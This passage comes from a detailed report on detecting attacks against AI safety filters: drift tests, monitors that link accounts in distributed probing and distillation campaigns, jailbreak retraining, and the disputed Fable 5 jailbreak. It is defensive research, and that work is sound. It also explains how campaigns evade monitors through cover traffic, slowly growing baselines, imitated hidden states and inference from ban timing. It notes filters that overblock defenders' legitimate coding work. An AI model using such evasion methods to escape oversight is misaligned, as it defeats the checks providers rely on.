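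Mixing harmless prompts from chat, code, creative writing and longer conversations also raised the KS test's false alarm rate, from 4.3% to 23.4% in Leong's tests. Recalibrating on the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. For CUSUM, one run produced constant false alarms and another showed almost no change. Leong couldn't reconcile the two results, so a provider would have to test CUSUM on its own traffic before relying on it.

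The most important weakness of monitoring a filter's own scores is that the monitor can miss successful attacks, because they give a prompt the same low score as a harmless one. Leong inserted 22 prompts that had beaten DeBERTa into streams and repeated the test 40 times with different settings. The monitor on DeBERTa's scores missed the attack in 38 runs. The same prompts raised Llama Guard's scores, and a monitor on those scores detected the change in 14 runs. That is not a reliable detection rate, because all 40 runs reused the same small set of prompts and the software cut off the tailored text in four of them. But it makes sense to monitor the canary's scores as well as the main filter's.

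Adjusting a filter automatically after an alarm proved difficult. Leong tried to restore its accuracy by giving more weight to old examples that resembled the new requests. This barely worked for three of the four filters, because the method separated old and new requests so completely that it gave all the old examples the same minimum weight. Compressing each request's internal representation to 32 numbers helped two filters under one type of change. A human should probably look at the new requests before anyone changes the threshold.

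### Comparing hidden states

The KS test uses one score per request, so it can miss a change that doesn't affect the scores. A provider can instead compare the internal activations of the model or the filter, which contain thousands of numbers per request. *A Witness Two-Sample Test* (2021) describes two common ways to build a two-sample test for such data. The first maps both groups of requests into a space of features and compares them there. The second trains a classifier to tell the groups apart, then tests it on requests that weren't used in training. If the classifier does better than guessing, the groups differ.

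Leong tried the first approach on the filters' internal states and detected all 120 changed streams as soon as 100 new requests had arrived. False alarm rates ranged from 0% to 10% across the four filters, with only 30 tests for each. The changed streams switched completely from one kind of prompt to another, so the result doesn't show how well the test would detect a few attacks among many ordinary requests.

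In 2026, *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* proposed a test for that harder problem. The test compares the main model's hidden states on a batch of prompts with those on an attack-free reference, and identifies which activation features differ. On a collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. The paper also found that the jailbreaks fell into two nearly unrelated groups, direct requests and requests wrapped in elaborate instructions. Harmless prompts divided the same way, so if ordinary users started writing more elaborate prompts, the change might look like the start of an attack.

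The attack-free reference may be the hardest part to get in practice. A provider can't be sure that last month's traffic contained no successful attacks, and the test will treat any it did contain as normal. Traffic from before a filter's launch avoids attacks tailored to that filter, but the older it is, the more ordinary use will have changed. Requests from verified, long-standing customers might be a reasonable compromise.

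Attackers might also learn to imitate normal hidden states. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) tested a detector that checks one prompt at a time against a direction associated with refusal. The detector caught almost none of the prompts that attackers optimised against it. Imitating a whole batch of ordinary traffic may be harder, but a few well-disguised prompts would hardly change a large batch.

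### Watching for movement to the weakest route

Attackers who find one route blocked may move to another, which should change the number of similar requests on each route. The evidence that monitoring these counts would work is indirect. Talos saw an attacker switch to an uncensored model after failing to get the first model to comply, but did not test whether a provider could detect such a switch from its own logs.

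Access routes to the same product differ in how often they moderate responses, even without attackers. In *Dual Standards*, Feldmann and Gosain (2026) sent the same sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT through their websites and their APIs. The websites moderated 18% of responses for both products, and the APIs moderated less. A provider that compared the two flag rates might mistake this permanent difference for an attack. Comparing each route's flag rate with its own past rate avoids this problem.

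Here is an example with invented weekly numbers. The provider counts requests for help writing exploits, before and after it makes the filter in its app stricter:

| Route | Requests before | Passed before | Requests after | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App | 4,000 | 2,800 | 3,700 | 1,850 |
| Cloud platform | 1,000 | 700 | 1,010 | 707 |
| Older model | 500 | 475 | 800 | 760 |

After the change, the older model passes 60% more of these requests, and its share of all passes rises from 12% to 23%. An alarm based on flag rates alone would not detect this, because the older model's flag rate stays at 5%. The change also looks like a success overall, because the total number of passed requests falls by 17%. The provider therefore has to watch the number of passes on each route as well as the flag rate.

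The provider must identify requests about exploits the same way throughout the comparison. If it uses the app's own filter to label them, changing the filter also changes the count. A separate classifier that runs on every route's logs avoids this, and the canary could serve as that classifier if nobody updates it during the comparison.

The older model might also have become more popular in general. Suppose its ordinary coding requests grew by 4% over the same period. At that rate, exploit requests would have grown from 500 to about 520, leaving about 280 of the 800 unexplained. That is close to the 300 requests that the app lost, which suggests that people moved from the app to the older model.

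Users who switch models after being blocked may be honest. A stricter filter also blocks more security professionals by mistake, and many of them will try another model, sometimes because the provider's own software redirects them. The provider should first use its logs to exclude these automatic fallbacks. It can then check whether the accounts that lost access in the app are the same ones sending similar requests to the older model, and whether those requests cause unusually many disagreements with the canary. Switching alone is weak evidence of an attack, but the provider can use it to decide which route to test next.

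A filter can also change without anyone intending it. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues simulated model updates by slightly disturbing the internal representations that a safety classifier reads. A shift of about one degree reduced the classifier from fairly good to no better than guessing, while its average confidence fell by only 14%. Real updates may disturb the representations less or more than the simulation did, but a classifier that nobody retrains after an update could start letting attacks through while its scores still look confident.

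Sending a fixed set of test requests through every route each day would help distinguish the two cases. The set should include borderline requests, since a weakened filter may still catch the obvious ones. If the test results change, the filter or the model has changed. If they stay the same while the live numbers change, users are behaving differently.

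## Detecting probing spread over many accounts

An attacker who spreads the search for a filter's weaknesses across a thousand accounts may send too few requests from each to set off an alarm. The best public evidence of activity on this scale comes from distillation campaigns, in which companies collected Claude's answers to train their own models. Most of those requests weren't tests of a filter, but the campaigns show how many accounts a determined organisation can get and how a provider can link them.

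### Campaigns that used thousands of accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Together they held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. They used proxy services, which resell access to Claude through large pools of fake accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

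The largest campaign in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) was much easier to see. Anthropic attributes it to Alibaba and counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 per account, a volume few ordinary customers reach.

At the other extreme, according to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 accounts. The accounts averaged fewer than six requests a day each, and real people had written the requests for their own purposes.

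The September report also describes something close to probing, in which one lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude's safeguards stopped the vast majority, and the lab then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked. A test of that size would take only two or three requests per account if it were spread over as many accounts as Moonshot's relay used.

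Another company, Zhipu, targeted Fable's cyber capabilities but gave up when the safeguards hindered it. Anthropic then saw Zhipu employees switch to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. So at least one well-resourced organisation has chosen which models to target by comparing their safeguards.

### Linking accounts by what they share

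Defenders usually uncover such a campaign through linkage, which means connecting accounts by something they share. In the February cases, Anthropic used IP addresses, details attached to each request, and information from other companies. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic used the request details to identify particular researchers at the company.

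Shared wording can link accounts too. Alibaba's software put the same fixed prompt into every request, which connected the accounts regardless of how they had paid. A prompt that looks harmless by itself can be revealing when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

One shared feature is rarely enough to link two accounts, because a large provider has so many pairs of accounts. A provider with 100,000 accounts has about 5 billion pairs. If two unrelated accounts have a 1 in 100,000 chance of sharing some feature, about 50,000 pairs will share it by coincidence. If they must also share a second, independent feature that is equally rare, the expected number of coincidental pairs falls to 0.5. However, real features are often not independent. For example, colleagues may share both an office network and a company card.

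Attackers can also hide the links between accounts. Anthropic says Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned that pool, the traffic quickly moved to a second one. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a link between two accounts may show only that they belong to the same proxy service.

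### Looking only at the requests

If linkage fails, the provider still has the text of the requests. The simplest approach ignores accounts and asks whether recent traffic as a whole looks different from past traffic. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, did this with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two groups of embeddings:

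MMD² = average similarity within the new group + average similarity within the old group − 2 × average similarity between the groups

The result is close to zero if the groups are alike. In windows of 1,500 requests, the test caught 59% of attacks that made up 5% of the traffic and 94% of those that made up 10%. It raised false alarms in 0.3% of harmless windows.

Those harmless windows came from the same collections of text as the reference traffic, so they didn't drift as real traffic does. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, October 2026) applied an MMD test to real weekly chatbot traffic. The test raised false alarms in 11.6% of cases, although its threshold was set for 1%, and caught 60% of one simulated campaign. It also couldn't identify which accounts the provider should investigate.

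Khilar built a monitor that can. It works in four steps.

First, it makes a topic fingerprint for each account. It turns every request into an embedding x and measures the embeddings with 300 random probes. For a probe ω, the account's fingerprint is

F(ω) = Σ e^(−iω·x)

where the sum runs over the account's requests. Each request acts as an arrow of length one, whose direction depends on its meaning. If an account keeps asking about one topic, the arrows point the same way and add up to a long one. If the topics vary, they mostly cancel.

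Second, the monitor compares the fingerprint with traffic from the previous four weeks:

y = S^(−1/2) (F − nm) / √n

Here n is the number of requests, m is the average fingerprint of one ordinary request, and S describes how ordinary requests vary. y is the account's deviation from normal, so a popular topic no longer stands out, and an account doesn't look unusual just because it sends many requests.

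Third, the monitor looks for accounts that deviate in the same direction. Khilar's most robust version subtracts the average deviation for the week, which removes changes that affect everybody, and then calculates a cosine for each pair of accounts:

cosine = (y₁ · y₂) / (|y₁| |y₂|)

The cosine between two accounts is 1 if they deviate in exactly the same direction and around 0 if they are unrelated. The monitor puts all the cosines in a table and finds the table's leading eigenvector, which gives each account a weight. The accounts most similar to one another get the largest weights. The monitor then selects the smallest group of accounts that together carry half the total weight as suspects.

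This can find a group even when no single pair looks suspicious. If 50 accounts have an average cosine of only 0.1 with one another, they produce an eigenvalue of about 49 × 0.1 = 4.9, because each account is compared with 49 others. One pair with the same cosine would produce an eigenvalue of 0.1.

Fourth, the monitor scores the suspect group by how strongly its requests concentrate on a broad topic compared with how much they repeat nearly the same text. It raises an alarm if the score is higher than the scores of 99% of past samples of ordinary traffic.

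The past samples have to be real weeks. Shuffling accounts or requests to create artificial ones would be easier, but it would break up the groups of similar users that exist in real traffic and make the threshold too low. Thresholds also go out of date. When Khilar set them only once, on early weeks, later weeks without a campaign raised alarms 12% of the time instead of 1%.

### The test on 17 unseen weeks

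Khilar developed the monitor on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, treating each anonymised internet address as an account. After fixing every setting, Khilar ran the monitor once on data from 17 later weeks. Fifty colluding accounts replaced 50 ordinary ones and together sent about 1,640 requests a week, so each was about as active as a typical user.

The table gives results for three versions of the monitor. The first gives more weight to accounts that deviate a lot. The second uses only the direction of the deviation, as described above. The third does the same but checks up to 20 suspect groups.

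| | Size and direction | Direction only | Direction only, several groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Plain campaign of maths questions | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| The same, half ordinary requests | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Real users' requests, chosen to favour maths | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Harmless evaluation from ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |

All three versions caught most of the plain campaigns. Detectors that judged each account separately had caught essentially none in the earlier weeks, so comparing accounts clearly helps. The actual false alarm rate was nearly twice the intended 1%, though this is a rough estimate based on only 17 weeks.

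When the first version raised an alarm in the earlier weeks, at least 94% of the accounts it flagged were colluders, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of all the colluders. An investigator would have a good starting point but would still need to find most of the campaign.

The test was much easier than real use in one way, because colluders made up between about a fifth and a half of the accounts. Among 100,000 customers, 50 colluders would be 0.05%. In separate runs on the earlier weeks, Khilar tried populations of 1,000 and 2,500 accounts, of which 0.4% to 2.5% were colluders. No detector both caught the campaigns and kept false alarms near the target.

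The colluders didn't become less similar to one another in larger populations. In artificial populations drawn from different weeks of the year, their average cosine similarity was around 0.6 among 10,000 accounts, well above the roughly 0.08 needed to stand out from random noise. But in the larger populations, some groups of ordinary users stood out more. The colluders formed the strongest pattern among 1,000 accounts, the second strongest among 2,500, and the fourth strongest among 10,000.

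### Benign coordination

Ordinary users often act alike without planning to. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's software may send nearly identical requests from several accounts. Defenders can therefore notice a probing campaign only if it looks more unusual than every such harmless group active in the same week. Khilar calls this limit the benign-coordination barrier.

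If some ordinary groups behave exactly like the campaign, no test can do well. Suppose such a group appears in a week with probability π, and the provider accepts a false alarm in a share α of ordinary weeks. Then

detection rate ≤ α / π

To see why, suppose the test catches the campaign with probability d. It must also raise an alarm with probability d in any week when the matching ordinary group appears, because the requests look the same. Those weeks alone produce false alarms at a rate of π × d, which can't exceed α. If α is 1% and a matching group appears in 5% of weeks, the provider can catch at most 20% of campaigns. Better software can exceed this limit only if it uses another feature that differs between the two groups.

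The barrier also varies over time. Khilar measured benign coordination by comparing the leading eigenvalue in real weeks with its value after shuffling requests among accounts. The ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the unseen weeks. A provider would have to keep measuring this ratio on its own traffic, which probably contains more automated requests than WildChat.

Relays may be the hardest case because their requests come from real users, so their accounts could look just like ordinary ones. The accounts might still differ, for instance because one account carries several people's unrelated conversations. Khilar did not simulate a relay, so nobody knows how much such differences would help defenders detect one.

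### How much a careful campaign can add

An attacker can also make a campaign less distinctive by copying the ordinary mix of topics and adding only a few extra requests on the topic that matters. Each extra request provides a little evidence, and as in the sequential test for a single account, the evidence builds up. Suppose ordinary users devote a share p of their requests to the topic and the attacker devotes a slightly larger share c. The evidence per request, in nats, is then about

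(c − p)² / (2p(1 − p))

Over n requests, the attacker wants the total to stay below ln(1/α). Since the number of extra requests is n(c − p), that limits it to about

√(2p(1 − p) × n × ln(1/α))

This is a square-root law. In WildChat, 1.48% of requests fell within the maths topic. A campaign that sends 1,640 requests a week for twelve weeks sends 19,680 altogether, and with α at 1% the formula gives

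√(2 × 0.0148 × 0.9852 × 19,680 × 4.605) ≈ 51

Ordinary users sending the same number of requests would ask about 291 maths questions. The attacker gets about 342, which is 51 more. Running the campaign four times as long only doubles that excess, to about 103.

The limit assumes an ideal monitor that knows which accounts to watch. A real provider doesn't know this, so an attacker could exceed the limit undetected. Khilar's monitors also missed campaigns far above the limit. In the campaign built from real users' requests, half the requests were about maths, and the best monitor caught it in only 4% of cases.

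### Three weaknesses of the monitor

Cover traffic (ordinary requests mixed in with the campaign) defeated two of the three versions. The version that used only direction still caught 57%, because cover traffic makes an account's deviation smaller without changing its direction much. If two accounts' deviations both shrink by half, the product of their sizes falls to a quarter, but the cosine stays the same. Detection rose to 89% with a different embedding model and to 96% when the monitor examined all of a week's accounts at once.

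Detection fell further when the campaign grew slowly over the eight weeks before the test, because the monitor had learned to treat the campaign as normal. The direction-only version's detection rate fell from 98% to 32%, and the other two versions' rates fell to 2% and 0%.

A longer history doesn't solve this. The alarm threshold is the 99th percentile of past scores, so the campaign's own scores determine it once they make up more than 1% of the history, and eight weeks is far more than that. Khilar recommends keeping an old, fixed copy of the reference data beside the current one. In an earlier test, a fixed reference raised detection of a growing campaign from 12% to 44%, but the false alarm rate rose to 5.2%.

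The third weakness is that the monitor also flags harmless evaluators. A team running a standard maths test from ten accounts set it off as often as the plain campaign did. Khilar had designed it to recognise the unusually varied questions in machine-generated training data, but coordinated questions written by people set it off even more often. It actually detects groups of accounts that share an unusual topic, whatever the reason.

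### Finding the rest of a group

A monitor is much more useful once linkage has identified some of the colluding accounts. Khilar started with 30% of the colluders and added the accounts whose requests deviated in the direction most similar to theirs. This method found 96% to 100% of the group among 2,500 to 10,000 accounts. The test assumed that the provider knew the size of the campaign and had an ideal threshold, so real results would be worse.

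Timing can extend a link too, as Khilar's *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) showed in November. Campaign software often has a fixed number of workers, programs that each send a request, wait for the answer and then send the next one from another account. The accounts therefore take turns. Individual accounts start and stop, but the total number of requests in progress hardly changes. Khilar measures this with the ratio

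R = variance of the total / sum of the variances for each account

R is 1 if the accounts are independent. For K workers that are busy a share b of the time and choose at random among M accounts, it is

R = (1 − b) / (1 − b/M)

With workers busy 80% of the time and 40 accounts, R is about 0.2. The number of workers cancels out of the formula.

Khilar added simulated campaigns to three hours of real logs from Chutes, a public service that runs AI models. Given a fifth of a campaign's accounts, the method ranked the rest among 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts. With only 20 minutes of data, it ranked a randomly chosen campaign account above a randomly chosen unrelated one 94% to 100% of the time for four common ways of dividing work among accounts. Searching for a simulated campaign without any starting accounts failed.

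The logs also contained what seem to be two real relays. In one, 46 accounts each completed between 183 and 191 requests in an hour. Random assignment would typically have made the counts differ from the average by about 14, so a program was almost certainly assigning requests to the accounts in turn. Khilar couldn't see who ran it, and sharing accounts may be legitimate on such a service.

Timing can show that accounts share software, but not why. A simulated company that spread its work over ten accounts looked exactly like a campaign. Some campaigns also have timing patterns that match ordinary use, and Khilar proves that no timing test can catch those without also flagging honest customers. The provider therefore needs independent evidence of misuse before it starts adding accounts to a group.

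### Throttling accounts at random

All these methods depend on what traffic normally looks like, which an attacker can influence. A provider can avoid this dependence with an experiment in which it slows down (throttles) a suspected group of accounts at random times and checks whether other accounts become busier. If they do, somebody is probably moving work from the throttled accounts to the others. Khilar notes that an advisory the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued in September 2026 with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA describes campaigns that switch to other routes automatically.

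In Khilar's simulation, the provider decided at random each week, for twelve weeks, whether to throttle the suspected group. It then watched the 50 other accounts whose requests were most similar and compared their activity in the two kinds of week. There are 2¹² = 4,096 possible schedules, or 4,094 without the two in which every week is the same. The p-value is

p = schedules with a difference at least as large / 4,094

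If the watched accounts are unrelated to the suspected group, their activity would have been the same under any schedule. The provider chose the real schedule at random from 4,094 possible schedules, so the chance that it produces one of the largest 1% of differences is only about 1%. This holds even if traffic drifts or the attacker has corrupted the baseline, because the randomness comes from the provider's choice.

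The test raised one false alarm in 120 runs where the accounts were unconnected. When the suspected group held about half the colluders, the test detected every campaign that moved its work elsewhere. Campaigns that didn't move their work lost 40% of that work.

But the test also flagged a legitimate team with a shared work queue in 82% to 98% of runs. Such a team has a good reason to move work when some of its accounts slow down. Khilar estimates that for each campaign detected, 16 to 42 legitimate accounts would be throttled for much of a quarter. A provider that is seriously worried about misuse is unlikely to wait that long, and a customer whose service keeps slowing down without explanation may leave.

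The timing study uses a gentler version of the same idea, in which the provider delays the end of randomly chosen answers by 150 milliseconds. If one program is using several accounts in turn, its next request, from a different account, also arrives slightly late. In tests of about 40 minutes, this method linked most of the groups of accounts that switched after every request, and it falsely linked none of 50 groups of simulated independent users. The signal disappears if the program's own timing is irregular, and this method can't distinguish a company using several accounts from an attack campaign either. It makes sense to try it first, though, because such a short delay does far less harm than weeks of throttling.

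### What carries over to probing

None of these studies examined accounts probing a filter for weaknesses. Their general approach should carry over, but probing differs from distillation in ways that could make it easier or harder to detect.

The defender's main advantage is that probing produces flags. A prober has to send requests that the filter may block, while distillation requests are often harmless individually. Suppose 200 accounts each send five requests, and filters flag 10% of those requests, compared with 0.4% of requests from ordinary users. In the sequential test described earlier, each request adds about 0.23 nats of evidence. One account provides about 1.2 nats, far below the 13.8 needed for an alarm. All 200 accounts together provide about 230 nats, which is more than enough if the provider already knows which accounts belong together.

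If the defender hasn't identified the group of accounts in advance, it has to allow for all the groups it might have picked. There are about e^1,440 ways to choose 200 accounts from 100,000, and a simple correction for trying them all raises the threshold by 1,440 nats, so the 230 nats of evidence fall far short. If payment records, shared wording or timing narrow the choice to 10,000 possible groups, the correction is only ln(10,000), or 9.2 nats. Even a rough method of linking accounts could therefore make a large difference. This calculation assumes that flags are independent. A security company's accounts would also raise the alarm.

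Flags also help with the benign-coordination barrier. In the earlier example, ordinary groups that resembled the campaign appeared in 5% of weeks (π), which limited detection to 20%. If only a quarter of those groups also set off the filters as often as a prober would, π falls to 1.25% and the limit rises to 80%. The remaining groups would mostly be security teams and evaluators, and a provider can ask many of them to register.

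Cover traffic hurts a distiller more than a prober. In Khilar's tests, a small model trained on a half-padded campaign learned about as much as it would have from a campaign half the size, and campaigns that escaped every detector lost at least 58% of the benefit. A jailbreak works just as well for a prober however many harmless requests surrounded its discovery. But cover traffic doesn't remove flags. If the prober in the example above adds one harmless request for each probe, the flag rate falls from 10% to about 5%, but the evidence per probe falls only from 0.23 to about 0.16 nats.

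UK AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's filters took about 660,000 queries, but a skilled person who practises elsewhere may need only dozens. If an attacker had as many accounts as the three companies in Anthropic's February report, 660,000 queries would be fewer than 28 per account. Khilar's main tests of the request monitor excluded accounts with fewer than ten requests a week, so they don't measure whether it would detect a prober who sends only two or three from each account.

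Timing might be a good way to detect automated probing. Software that revises a prompt after each block has to wait for the result before it sends the next version, so it stops and starts like the programs in Khilar's study. A team of people typing by hand would probably leave a much weaker pattern.

A provider could test most of this directly by giving an authorised testing team several hundred accounts, letting them attack a filter, and measuring how soon each method finds the accounts in live traffic. The test should include the provider's real mix of customers, because the number of false alarms depends largely on how many legitimate evaluators and shared accounts there are.

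### The privacy cost

To monitor groups, a provider has to compare the requests of people who have done nothing to attract suspicion. Khilar warns that combining everybody's requests into one statistic can also open side channels, through which an outsider could learn about other people's activity. For example, someone might send requests on a subject and guess from the provider's reaction whether many others were asking about it.

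The provider doesn't have to keep everybody's conversations for months. To compare a new week with the past, Khilar's monitor needs the average and variation of earlier fingerprints, and old scores for setting the threshold. A provider could calculate these and then delete the text on its usual schedule, though it would still need recent conversations for an investigator to read after an alarm. The timing method needs no text, but it requires a detailed record of when each customer was active.

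False alarms can also intrude on users' privacy. Khilar estimates that the version that checks several groups would flag about 160 harmless accounts a week in a population of 100,000. Reading those accounts' conversations would mean more than 8,000 intrusions a year. Reviewers could start with the topics, flags and shared wording, and open whole conversations only if these still look suspicious.

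Relays send providers data from people who may not know that the provider has it. Anthropic found names, email addresses and company information from hundreds of end users in requests that Xiaomi had passed to Claude. Moonshot's relay carried live passwords and other credentials from an engineer who believed the requests were going to Moonshot's own model. An investigator who opens a relay's account may therefore read the private work of the relay's victims.

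## Responding to an alarm and rating the weakness found

An investigator who opens a suspicious account has to decide what to do about the user and whether the user has found a real gap in the filter. If an attack has worked, fixing the gap is usually more urgent than dealing with the user, because banning one account leaves the gap open to everyone else. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's staff usually investigate the activity, try to work out who is behind it, ban the accounts, use the findings to improve the filters, and then share some of what they learned with governments and the public. That order suits a slow campaign, but when a jailbreak already works, the provider should probably start fixing the filter before it knows who is responsible.

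### Reviewing, slowing and banning accounts

Most alarms need a human reviewer, because researchers and evaluators set them off too. In the earlier example, ten million accounts raised up to 1,000 false alarms a month by chance. Reviewing 1,000 alarms at 20 minutes each would take more than 330 hours. A stronger classifier can sort the alarms first, and Anthropic described in 2025 how it runs more powerful classifiers offline to look for possible jailbreaks. Reviewers also need to know the subject, because somebody with no laboratory experience may not be able to tell a useful answer about growing viruses from a useless one.

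During the review, the provider can limit how many requests the account makes. This is easy to reverse and does an honest customer little harm, but it hinders only attacks that need many queries. At 50 requests a day per account, UK AISI's attack with 660,000 queries would take 13 days even with 1,000 accounts. An attack prepared on another system and needing only 40 queries would finish the same day.

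A ban cuts off the account, although a determined attacker will replace it. Bans can also help the attacker work out what the defender detects. If an account is banned soon after its user changes tactics, the new tactics were probably noticed, and somebody with many accounts can compare the ones that lasted with the ones that didn't. Delaying each ban by a random amount of time, as Chen and colleagues proposed for image classifiers, makes this comparison harder. Closing a group of linked accounts on the same day hides even more, since the attacker can't tell which account led the defender to the others. Both methods leave the attacker with access for longer, which may be acceptable while the filter is still blocking the requests, but not once harmful answers are getting through.

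Asking for identification is better suited to customers who may well be honest, such as security professionals whose work resembles probing. They have to give up some privacy, and some will leave instead. The checks also have to be in place before an emergency. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. In its guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider whether they need such checks.

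### Repairing the filter and checking the other routes

Even a good filter needs regular repairs because jailbreaks change. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly they change. They collected about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from a website where users voted for the ones that worked. For each day, the researchers drew ten at random, giving more weight to those that were popular or gaining votes.

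A filter trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. The team then tried retraining it every week on its own verdicts. Each new prompt received whatever label the current filter gave it and joined the training data, so nobody had to label anything after the first month. These are the average miss rates at two false positive rates:

| False positive rate | Missed by the fixed filter | Missed with weekly retraining |
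|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

This worked as well as retraining with human labels for all the earlier data. It worked because jailbreaks changed slowly, so a filter trained on last week's could recognise most of this week's. But if the filter passes an entirely new kind of jailbreak, retraining teaches it that the new kind is harmless. An attacker might cause this on purpose, but the study assumes that attackers don't adapt to the filter. Real traffic is also probably harder to filter than the 3,000 prompts from the website, which came from only 76 templates with different harmful requests inserted, so the retrained filter had often seen the template before.

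Piet and colleagues built a second system for new kinds of attack that starts from the model's harmful answers. A language model separates the jailbreak from the harmful request inside it, which it did correctly 95% of the time. The system then combines the jailbreak with ten other requests, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small model. If the answers cover enough kinds of harm, the jailbreak is probably universal. This system missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, so it was less accurate than the retrained filter, but it caught some unfamiliar attacks that the filter missed. A human could use its results to label new attacks correctly before the next retraining.

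A provider that has only one example of a new jailbreak can have a language model write many variations of it, then train the filter on them. Peng and colleagues proposed this method in 2024 and called it "rapid response". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, point out that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They offer this as a reply to Google's argument that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines.

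The provider can also use the separated jailbreak to check other routes, by combining it with a standard set of harmful requests and sending them through every app, cloud platform and older model. Testers should start with models built on the same pretrained model, since old jailbreaks are most likely to carry over to them. They should include reworded versions, because a route that blocks the exact prompt may miss a slightly changed one. The provider should also repair every route at about the same time, since a new block on one gives attackers a reason to try the others.

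### The public claim against Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. By then, participants in an outside bug bounty had tested its safeguards for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, according to The Hacker News (2026). Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* adds that Anthropic had disclosed early progress by UK AISI towards one.

Shortly after the release, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" the model. The evidence was screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, along with what was supposedly Fable's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) accepted that somebody had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks.

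Anthropic disagreed, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused in conversation, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not bypassed the separate classifiers. It also said that some of the answers didn't come from Fable 5, that the rest contained only general information from public sources, and that a wider review of recent use had found no sign of anyone getting dangerous help.

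Both sides could be partly right, because they seem to mean different things by a jailbreak. A model has a real weakness if its own refusals can be overcome, but this matters much less if the filters still block the most dangerous answers. Anthropic's point about other models is weaker than it sounds, because a fallback model's answer still reaches the user through Fable. In the later tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack came through a fallback model. It also matters how useful the answers were, which is hard to judge from screenshots. Anthropic had the logs, but it also had an obvious interest in the conclusion.

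### The export-control order

Fable went offline because of a different finding. On the afternoon of 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

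Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, that the letter gave no details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that recalling models over such findings would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It also said the demonstration had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Only Anthropic's fuller account of 30 June, which traces the order to the report by Amazon researchers, mentions that the model had also produced code showing how to exploit one of them.

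Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report because Anthropic privately asked for an opinion on it. According to Moussouris's account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but helped with ordinary repairs to it. The researchers then needed several manual steps to produce scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris argued that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse for defenders. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the order, CyberScoop reports, and Senator Mark Warner questioned whether security was the government's real motive.

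The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day with the new classifier for the Amazon technique. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

The classifier's block rate of over 99% applies only to that technique, and someone who keeps trying could still get through. That hardly matters here, because Anthropic says the technique only ever gave access to routine defensive work.

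The new classifier also blocked harmless coding and debugging more often. So Moussouris was too pessimistic about whether Anthropic could stop the technique, but right that stopping it would hurt defenders. After the model came back online, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". By September, Anthropic's rules for Fable 5.1 allowed people to look for vulnerabilities in source code. That suggests Anthropic tightened the filter more to get the model back online than because what it blocked was dangerous.

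### Anthropic's draft severity scale

In June, the two sides had no agreed way to rate how serious the finding was. A month later, UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within hours, according to the July 2026 issue of *Policy Pulse*, a security research newsletter. *Policy Pulse* calls this the same pattern that forced Fable offline. But the Amazon jailbreak was narrow by Anthropic's account, and a universal jailbreak is much worse.

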